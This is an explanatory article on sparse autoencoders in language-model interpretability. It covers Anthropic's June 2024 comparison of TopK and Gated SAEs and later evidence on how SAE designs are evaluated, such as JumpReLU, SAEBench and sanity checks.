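# Anthropic's June 2024 Circuits Update on TopK and Gated Sparse Autoencoders

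## Sparse autoencoders before the June 2024 note

In June 2024 Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly, of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, published *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to Standard SAEs*, which tested two new kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) against the kind their team already used. The note appeared in *Circuits Updates*, the team's series of informal posts. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these posts like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper".

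A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Researchers use SAEs in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can understand, because the most obvious parts, the neurons, are mostly uninterpretable.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and in many layers each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so labelling each neuron isn't enough to understand the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean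 text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) assumes that a network represents a feature (some property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses those can store far more features than it has neurons, so the features can't each have their own neuron.

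Because the directions overlap, a readout of one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, since two overlapping features are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a tiny network that had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

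In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72° apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a readout along either neighbour gives cos 72°, about 0.31, and a readout along either of the two farther directions gives about −0.81. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it removes the −0.81 but not the 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the remaining interference, but it also reduces the active feature's readout by 0.31. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where they write that a nonlinear decoder suppresses rare, small interference but shrinks the true values. Shrinkage of this kind is also the best-known defect of the standard SAE.

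Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy results. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if features have orthogonal directions rotated away from the neuron axes, neurons will respond to several features even though the directions do not overlap. Under either superposition or rotation, the neuron is the wrong unit, and it makes sense to look for directions instead.

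### How a standard SAE works

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, one can try to recover the set from many such vectors. This standard problem is called dictionary learning, and an SAE is one way to solve it approximately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer, the smallest version of the architecture behind today's language models. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

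An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ with $D$ entries and computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $e_i$ is a learned vector that the encoder compares with $x$, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths:

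$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is the learned direction of feature $i$, and $c$ is another learned offset. In this literature, "feature" can mean either a property that the language model represents or a unit of the SAE together with its direction $d_i$. The formulas do not guarantee that a unit matches such a property. Some papers avoid the ambiguity by calling the SAE's units latents.

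Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2 \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over activation vectors, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. Papers report it as mean squared error (MSE) or convert it to the share of variance explained. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the SAE's feature activations, so training pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy.

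Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, training could halve a feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), Conerly and four colleagues instead let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty. They thought this was the most important of their changes since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

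Ideally, training would penalise L0, the average number of features active on a token. But L0 is a count, and a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient. The L1 penalty does provide one, but Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, a paper on a later design called the JumpReLU SAE, that it penalises the size of activations as well as their number. In the simplest case, a single feature has a direction of length one and a true strength $a$. The SAE's activation $f$ is then the value that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore switches off weak features, as intended, but it also makes every surviving feature too small by $\lambda/2$.

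The other common problem is dead features, which almost never activate and so waste parameters and training compute. Anthropic's team counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens.

### The April 2024 recipe

In the training procedure described in the April update, the team scales the activations so that the same $\lambda$ means the same thing across models of different sizes. It raises $\lambda$ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. By default, $\lambda$ is 5 and training runs for 200,000 steps. With this setup, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end, and the team did not use any techniques to revive them.

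The update also lists results for SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs) of a small, four-layer transformer. The results show the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The last column gives the fraction of the model's next-token loss that the SAE recovers, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

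| λ | L0 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

From the first row to the last, the number of active features falls by a factor of nine and the error rises by a factor of 2.7, so no row is better than another on both measures. Showing that one SAE design beats another therefore requires comparing them at equal sparsity or comparing their whole curves of error against sparsity. These comparisons still need care because L0 can be unstable, as Anthropic's April update warns. The update mentions cases where training for twice as long with half the features changed the MSE by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

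### *Scaling Monosemanticity*

All of this work used small models, and it was an open question whether SAEs would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed it, so training takes less compute, and the middle layer because they expected it to hold the more interesting, abstract features.

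They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all with $\lambda$ at 5. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Roughly 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the April figure of under 1% did not hold for the bigger model and dictionaries. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live features, about 11 times as many as the smallest, despite being 32 times the size.

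Still, the live features were often easy to interpret. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text in several languages and in images, although the SAE had trained on text alone. When the researchers set that feature to ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Single examples like this prove little about the typical feature, so the team also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons using automated interpretability. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each unit and then predicted its activations on text it had not yet seen. The features scored significantly higher on average. They were also not just copies of the model's neurons, since for 82% of the features examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

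Some of the added features in the larger SAEs split concepts that smaller SAEs already covered. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Shi and colleagues therefore treat an SAE's width as a property of the fitted dictionary, not a count of what the model represents. Even the largest SAE lacked features for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data, and they estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live features.

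Training SAEs at that scale takes a lot of compute, so the team used scaling laws to plan how to allocate it. The compute needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount can train a wide SAE briefly or a narrower one for longer. The researchers trained many SAEs across that range and recorded the lowest loss they could reach with each amount of compute. That loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of features and the best number of steps also rose as power laws, the number of features somewhat faster. Anthropic had reported a first analysis of this kind in April, on the four-layer transformer. The May paper applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and used it to choose the number of steps for the largest run.

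A scaling law can only help researchers lower the loss, however, and Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for their real aim, which is to find features that people can understand and that account for what the model does. They had found that SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, or to tell afterwards whether they had chosen well. I think the 34-million-feature run illustrates how weakly the loss can be connected to the team's real aim. The team chose the length of the run to minimise the loss, and two thirds of the features still died.

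Shrinkage was another known weakness, and the team believed it significantly harmed SAEs of any size. They had already tried to fix it by replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function. This improved the proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable, for reasons the team could not explain.

Other groups were working on the same weakness. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Gated SAE, which determines separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* followed in June with the TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest activations on each token and needs no L1 penalty. After the tanh experiment, Anthropic's team did not consider better metrics enough to recommend either design. They also needed to know whether either one could reconstruct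 activations more accurately without making the features harder to understand.

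## What the note compared and what it found

TopK and Gated SAEs both remove shrinkage, the tendency of a standard SAE to underestimate how strongly its features are active. They do this in different ways, and Cunningham and Conerly found that one side effect is more common in one design than in the other.

### Shrinkage

Take a single feature whose direction has length one and whose true strength on some token is 10. Let $\lambda$ be 5, the default in Anthropic's April recipe. The standard loss is then

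$$(10-f)^2 + 5f$$

where $f$ is the activation that the SAE assigns to the feature. The accurate answer, $f = 10$, has no error but costs 50 in penalty. Lowering $f$ a little saves more penalty than it adds in error, and this remains true until the slope of the loss reaches zero:

$$-2(10-f)+5=0, \qquad f=7.5$$

At that point the error is 6.25 and the penalty is 37.5, for a total of 43.75. The SAE understates the feature by a quarter but is no sparser, because the feature is still active.

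Every surviving feature loses 2.5 from its strength, so weaker features lose a larger share of their value. A feature of strength 100 loses 2.5%, and a feature of strength 5 loses half.

Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* presents evidence that scaling a standard SAE's activations back up after training isn't enough. The penalty can also lead the SAE to learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling doesn't correct.

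The L1 penalty isn't the only cause of shrinkage. As in the pentagon example, lowering a feature's offset to remove small false readouts also shrinks the true ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a threshold avoids this. If the readout reaches 2 when the feature is absent and 10 when it is present, a threshold at 3 removes the 2 and leaves the 10 unchanged. TopK and Gated SAEs both have a cut-off of this kind.

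### How a TopK SAE works

A TopK SAE computes a readout $z_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$ for every feature, just as a standard SAE does. It then keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If four features have readouts of 10, 6, 3 and 2 and K is 2, the SAE keeps the 10 and the 6 and discards the 3 and the 2. Because the activation function limits the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the surviving activations. The main term of the loss is the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$. Researchers can also choose L0 directly by setting K, whereas with a standard SAE they have to try several values of $\lambda$ and see what L0 each one gives.

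The design has two drawbacks. It allows the same number of features on every token, however simple or complicated the token is, and it makes features compete. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, note that a feature can stay inactive just because others are more strongly active. If K is 2, a feature with a readout of 3 is set to zero on a token where two others have readouts of 10 and 6, but it stays active on a token where the others have readouts of 2 and 1. To avoid this, once training is over, He and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold that leaves K features active on average.

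Finding the K largest readouts also requires a partial sort, which makes training less efficient. TopK SAEs can still have dead features, so OpenAI's version adds an auxiliary loss term to reduce their number.

### How a Gated SAE works

The encoder of a standard SAE does two jobs at once: it detects which features are present and it estimates their strength. The penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second. A Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each feature:

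$$\pi_i = g_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{mag}})$$

The first number, $\pi_i$, controls the gate. If it is above zero, the feature is active and its activation is $m_i$. If not, the activation is zero, whatever $m_i$ happens to be:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} m_i & \text{if } \pi_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $h_i$ share a direction and differ only in length, so the SAE needs just two extra numbers per feature. Learning the vectors separately would double the encoder's parameters. Sharing a direction slightly improved performance in the DeepMind team's tests. It also makes the encoder mathematically equivalent to one that applies a separate threshold to each feature, the form that Rajamanoharan and colleagues later used for the JumpReLU SAE.

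The gate is harder to train than the strengths. It is either open or closed, so, like L0, it provides no useful gradient. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* solves this with a loss that uses the positive part of $\pi_i$ in place of the gate's on-or-off output:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}(f)\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

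The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, which trains the strengths. The second is the L1 penalty, which applies only to the gate and pushes gates shut. The third measures how well the gate's own numbers would reconstruct $x$ if they were used as activations, which pushes the gates of useful features open. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't alter the directions the SAE uses for its real output. Running the decoder twice raises the compute for a training step by about 50%.

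Shrinkage still occurs in a Gated SAE, but it does no harm. For the feature of strength 10, the second and third terms sum to $(10-\pi)^2 + 5\pi$, the same expression as before, so $\pi$ settles at 7.5. Since 7.5 is above zero, the gate opens, and the SAE takes the feature's activation from $m$, which is not penalized and can settle at 10.

The table below shows the three designs applied to a token with four features of strengths 10, 6, 3 and 2. For simplicity, the features' directions have length one and are at right angles.

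| Design | Activations | Active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, λ = 5 | 7.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 22.75 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Gated, λ = 5 | 10, 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 4 |

Both new designs have a lower error than the standard SAE without using more features. The table doesn't show which of the two is better, because a TopK SAE with K = 3 would give the same result as the Gated one. In a real model the two designs differ because the TopK SAE ranks the features on every token, while the Gated SAE turns each feature on or off separately.

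### What the original papers had shown

The DeepMind team compared Gated SAEs with standard ones on the single-layer model GELU-1L and on two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the larger models they trained SAEs on several layers and on different parts of each layer. They gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to make up for the extra compute Gated SAEs need. They measured L0 and the share of the model's loss the SAE recovered, and the Gated SAEs had the better trade-off between the two at every site. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction.

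The evidence on interpretability was weaker. In a small double-blind study, human raters judged Gated and standard features about equally interpretable, but the team could not conclusively determine whether either kind was better.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared several designs with 32,768 features each. At a given L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than the standard SAE and ProLU, another design with learned thresholds, and an error comparable to Gated's. OpenAI also trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, so the design worked on a large model. The paper's measures of feature quality, which include how well an explanation accounts for a feature's activations, generally improved as the SAEs grew.

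These results gave Anthropic good reason to try both designs, but they did not show how much its own SAEs would gain. The standard SAE in the DeepMind paper followed the 2023 recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had since changed, so some of the advantage might disappear against a better-trained standard SAE. Such differences remain a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that studies of SAE variants may use different baselines, models, sparsity constraints and evaluation criteria, and that benchmark results vary by metric.

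### What Cunningham and Conerly found

The team's news feed, as relayed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, dates the update to 28 June 2024 and calls it a "topk and gated SAE investigation". Two later papers describe parts of it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite it for how interpretable the features were and how often they were active, and He and colleagues cite it for its scoring method. Neither paper gives the language model, the SAE sizes or any of the note's figures, so the papers show the direction of the differences but not how large they were.

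Neither paper credits the note with a positive finding, such as lower reconstruction error than a standard SAE at the same L0, so the evidence for that advantage in June 2024 comes from the DeepMind and OpenAI papers. Neither paper credits the note with testing whether the comparison changes as the SAEs or the language model get larger.

Cunningham and Conerly did not find a difference in interpretability between TopK and Gated features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe their own ratings, in which the two scored about the same, as consistent with this finding. The result was encouraging after the tanh experiment, in which better metrics had come with less interpretable features. But it compares only the two new designs, which could both be less interpretable than the standard SAE. The original Gated paper's only evidence against that possibility is a small, inconclusive human study.

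The note's scoring method has had a longer life than most details of an informal post. He and colleagues adapted its rubric, which grades a feature from 1 to 5 according to how consistent its activating examples are:

| Score | What the examples look like |
|---|---|
| 5 | They all fit one clear pattern |
| 4 | They fit a clear pattern, with one or two exceptions |
| 3 | There is a clear pattern overall, but quite a few examples don't fit it |
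| 2 | They share a broad theme but have no clear structure |
| 1 | They have no pattern that the rater can see |

In He and colleagues' version, the language model GPT-4o reads the 20 text passages that activate a feature most strongly, then describes the feature and scores it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) contains a prompt for a language model to write a short explanation and give a score, with the same five levels.

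This is an easier test than the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where the second model had to predict a feature's activations on unseen text. The rubric scores a feature only on whether its examples resemble each other. A feature could score 5 because all its examples are about bridges, even if it stays inactive on most other passages about bridges.

Looking only at the strongest examples causes another problem, which He and colleagues acknowledge. In standard SAEs, weak activations tend to have less to do with a feature's apparent meaning. TopK SAEs are designed to remove weak activations, so they may have an advantage even if the designs score equally on the top 20 passages.

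On the negative side, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Cunningham and Conerly found that TopK SAEs tended to have more dense features (those active on a large share of tokens) than Gated SAEs, and that these features tended to be less interpretable when L0 was high.

A few dense features can raise L0 substantially, because L0 is the sum, over all features, of the share of tokens on which each one is active. In an SAE with 131,072 features and an L0 of 50, the average feature is active on about 0.04% of tokens. A feature active on 20% of tokens adds as much to L0 as roughly 500 average ones. Thirty such features would account for 6 of the 50 features active on a typical token.

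TopK and Gated features can get similar ratings even though TopK has more of these less interpretable features, because such features are rare. In the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.06% of features were active on more than 10% of tokens, so a random sample of 100 features would usually contain none. These features therefore barely affect an average over randomly chosen features, but someone who uses the SAE to see which features are active on a particular sentence will see them often.

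Dense features may also be part of the reason some SAEs reconstruct so well. JumpReLU SAEs have more of them than Gated SAEs and also reconstruct activations more accurately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think that changing the JumpReLU loss to discourage dense features might lower its accuracy towards that of Gated SAEs, which may already be close to the best an SAE can do without dense features. If the same is true of TopK, its extra dense features would be hard to remove without losing accuracy.

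A low interpretability rating also doesn't prove that a dense feature is a mistake. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) later linked many dense features to information the language model represents, such as a token's position in a sentence. A feature that tracks position can be active on thousands of passages with no topic in common, so a rater looking for a shared theme could easily give it a 1.

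## Whether better reconstruction held up and what it is worth

In July 2024, Google DeepMind published the JumpReLU SAE and compared it with both TopK and Gated SAEs. Anthropic later based its training recipe on JumpReLU. By 2026, though, several groups had found reasons to doubt that a lower reconstruction error means better features.

### How a JumpReLU SAE works

A JumpReLU SAE computes the usual readout $z_i$ for each feature and compares it with a threshold $\theta_i$, which it learns separately for every feature:

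$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on L0 itself:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features}) \right]$$

Every active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever its strength, so shrinking a feature without turning it off doesn't reduce this penalty. If $\lambda$ is 9 and a single feature has a direction of length one and an accurate readout, keeping the feature adds 9 to the loss. Dropping it adds its squared strength, which is 100 for a strength of 10 and 4 for a strength of 2. The best threshold is therefore 3, where keeping and dropping add the same amount, and a feature of strength 10 keeps its full value.

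Gradient descent can't find that threshold directly because, like L0, it provides no useful gradient on a single token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got around this by considering the average loss over many tokens. If the threshold rises slightly, the few tokens with readouts just above it lose the feature. Each of these tokens adds $\theta^2$ to the error and saves $\lambda$, so in this example the slope of the average loss is

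$$(\theta^2 - \lambda)\, p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of readouts at the threshold. At a threshold of 2 the slope is negative, so training raises the threshold. At 4 it is positive, so training lowers it. In practice the slope has to be estimated, and training does this from the tokens whose readouts fall within a small window around the threshold. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy and too wide a window makes it biased. The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder train purely to reconstruct.

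### Reconstruction compared again

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 features each on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained them on the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP (the block that contains the neurons) at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens. Their main measure was how much the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's next-token loss.

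At equal L0, JumpReLU was consistently more accurate than Gated and at least as accurate as TopK, often slightly more so. It also took less compute to train than either, because it needs neither a sort nor a second pass through the decoder. The team called it a "mild improvement" and cautioned that the results came from a single language model, although early experiments on the Pythia models looked similar.

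This comparison did not include a standard SAE, so it could not show whether the new designs beat a well-trained one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did include one. It compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M with one software library and the same amount of data for each. For the standard design it cites Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, while the baseline in DeepMind's Gated paper followed the 2023 recipe. The standard SAE still recovered the least of the model's loss. *SAEBench* lists Anthropic's August 2024 update among the earlier work that agrees.

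The order of the other designs depended on L0. Among SAEs with 65,000 features and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. (BatchTopK picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.) At an L0 between 100 and 500, these four did about equally well, and the standard SAE still did worse.

The newer designs have continued to outperform the standard SAE, but their ranking has varied between tests. JumpReLU came slightly ahead of TopK in DeepMind's tests and slightly behind it in SAEBench. This may be partly because DeepMind trained its SAEs on 16 times as many tokens as SAEBench did.

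The evidence on TopK and Gated SAEs has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues point out that published comparisons of the two match SAE widths, measure accuracy and prevent dead features in different ways, so the ranking depends on the protocol. For example, DeepMind compensated for the extra compute that a Gated SAE needs in its Gated paper, while OpenAI gave every design the same number of features.

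### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic did not adopt TopK or Gated SAEs as published. Its January 2025 *Circuits Updates* included a new training recipe, by Conerly, Cunningham and four other researchers, that used JumpReLU. The encoder therefore had the same form as a Gated one, but the loss differed from both the Gated loss and DeepMind's JumpReLU loss.

In place of DeepMind's L0 penalty, the team used

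$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\left(4\, f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2\right)$$

The tanh function rises steeply, then levels off at 1. If the feature directions have length one, activations of 0.1, 1 and 10 add about 0.38, 1 and 1 to the sum, whereas under an L1 penalty they would add 0.1, 1 and 10. The tanh penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features and does almost nothing to shrink strong activations. Unlike a count, it also has a useful gradient for weak activations. The team used the gradients through the threshold to train all the SAE's parameters, while DeepMind had used them to train only the thresholds.

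In experiments before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team found that a tanh penalty made features less interpretable. The January recipe used the penalty again, alongside JumpReLU, but the team did not report whether it still made features less interpretable.

The recipe also adds a very small penalty on features that are inactive on a token, which pushes them towards their thresholds and gives them a chance to become useful. The team found this "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". The team set the starting offsets so that about 10,000 features are active on each token when training begins, and raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the whole run.

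The team warned that it had not "extensively ablated all the decisions", meaning it had not systematically removed or changed each part to see whether it mattered. It also published no comparison with TopK or Gated SAEs. The recipe is therefore weak evidence about which design is best, though it is a good indication of what Anthropic chose to use.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) independently tested Anthropic's recipe on artificial data with an average of 11 active features per example. The SAE's L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU SAEs trained this way were also much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a known concept from a handful of SAE features. The researchers suspect that JumpReLU benefits from having a separate threshold for each feature,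 since a trained BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all of them.

### Whether lower error means better features

Reconstruction error is convenient because it needs no labels, but an SAE can have low error and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited features. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly with just one active feature per token by storing each activation as its own feature, which would explain nothing.

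SAEBench therefore uses eight metrics. One of them measures feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on the rest, because features for those particular words already encode their first letter. Absorption makes the SAE sparser, since one feature is active instead of two, but the general feature becomes harder to predict.

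Another metric uses a classifier that is meant to recognise people's professions but has also learned to rely on their gender. The researchers switch off a small number of SAE features related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. It should improve if those features contain all the information about gender and little else.

Matryoshka SAEs do well on both of these metrics. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger parts that each contain the previous one. This encourages the smallest part to learn and keep general features. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka was the best design on five of the eight metrics, despite reconstructing activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka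 generally improved.

The ranking of other designs could also reverse depending on the metric. Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than p-annealing SAEs, which use a modified sparsity penalty, but consistently did worse on absorption.

Matryoshka's advantage did not appear on the profession test with the smaller model, Pythia-160M, and was often absent at an L0 above 200. Shi and colleagues also note that experiments on board-game models, where researchers know the true features, did not separate Matryoshka from other designs. Still, Matryoshka did best on most of SAEBench's metrics, and someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would have rejected it.

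In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with too low an L0 can reduce its error by learning the wrong features. This is a more basic problem with plots of error against L0, which present L0 as a free choice.

For example, suppose that features A and B each have strength 1 and point in perpendicular directions, and that the SAE can use only one unit per token. A unit pointing along A misses all of B on a token with both features, for an error of 1. A unit pointing halfway between A and B reconstructs that token perfectly but has an error of 0.5 on a token with A alone. If more than a third of the tokens with A also have B, the mixed unit has the lower average error. Even when the features coincide less often, tilting the unit slightly towards B reduces the average error.

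Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an MSE of 2.73, while one built from the true features and restricted to the same L0 had an MSE of 4.88. Comparing their MSE at equal sparsity would therefore have favoured the wrong SAE. Training found the true features at an L0 of 11, and at an L0 of 18 it mixed some features but still got many right.

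Real models have no known correct L0, so the researchers looked for signs of the same problem. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, and that many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. If their diagnosis is right, it also affects how to read SAEBench's ranking. The newer designs differed most clearly in accuracy at an L0 below 100, where an SAE may lower its error partly by mixing features. They differed little at an L0 of around 200.

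In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on harder artificial data. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct L0. In the more realistic of their two settings, some features were far more common than others. There, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

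This result is encouraging for TopK. The researchers think its strict limit on the number of active features per token leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the features in their data occurred independently, unlike features in language, so the advantage may not carry over to a real model. The result also shows that SAEs that explain the same share of the variance can still differ widely in how many true features they find.

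For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose training they had deliberately restricted. They used three kinds of restriction:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
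- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The restricted SAEs should have done much worse than fully trained SAEs if the standard metrics measured what SAEs learn. In the paper's main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts in the model. They explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained SAEs.

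The strongest of these results come from soft-frozen decoders, which are not fully random because they still have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its initial direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the initial one, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs with a fully frozen decoder or encoder explained only about 60% of the variance, and those with a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 on fact editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for fully trained ones. Sparse probing can't be defended in the same way, because at an L0 of 225 a BatchTopK SAE with completely random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

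Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Tests on practical tasks

Another way to judge SAEs is to test whether they help with tasks people already care about. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried this with 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had run a headline on its front page. For each task, they picked the best of several ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. When they added SAE-based classifiers to the options, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

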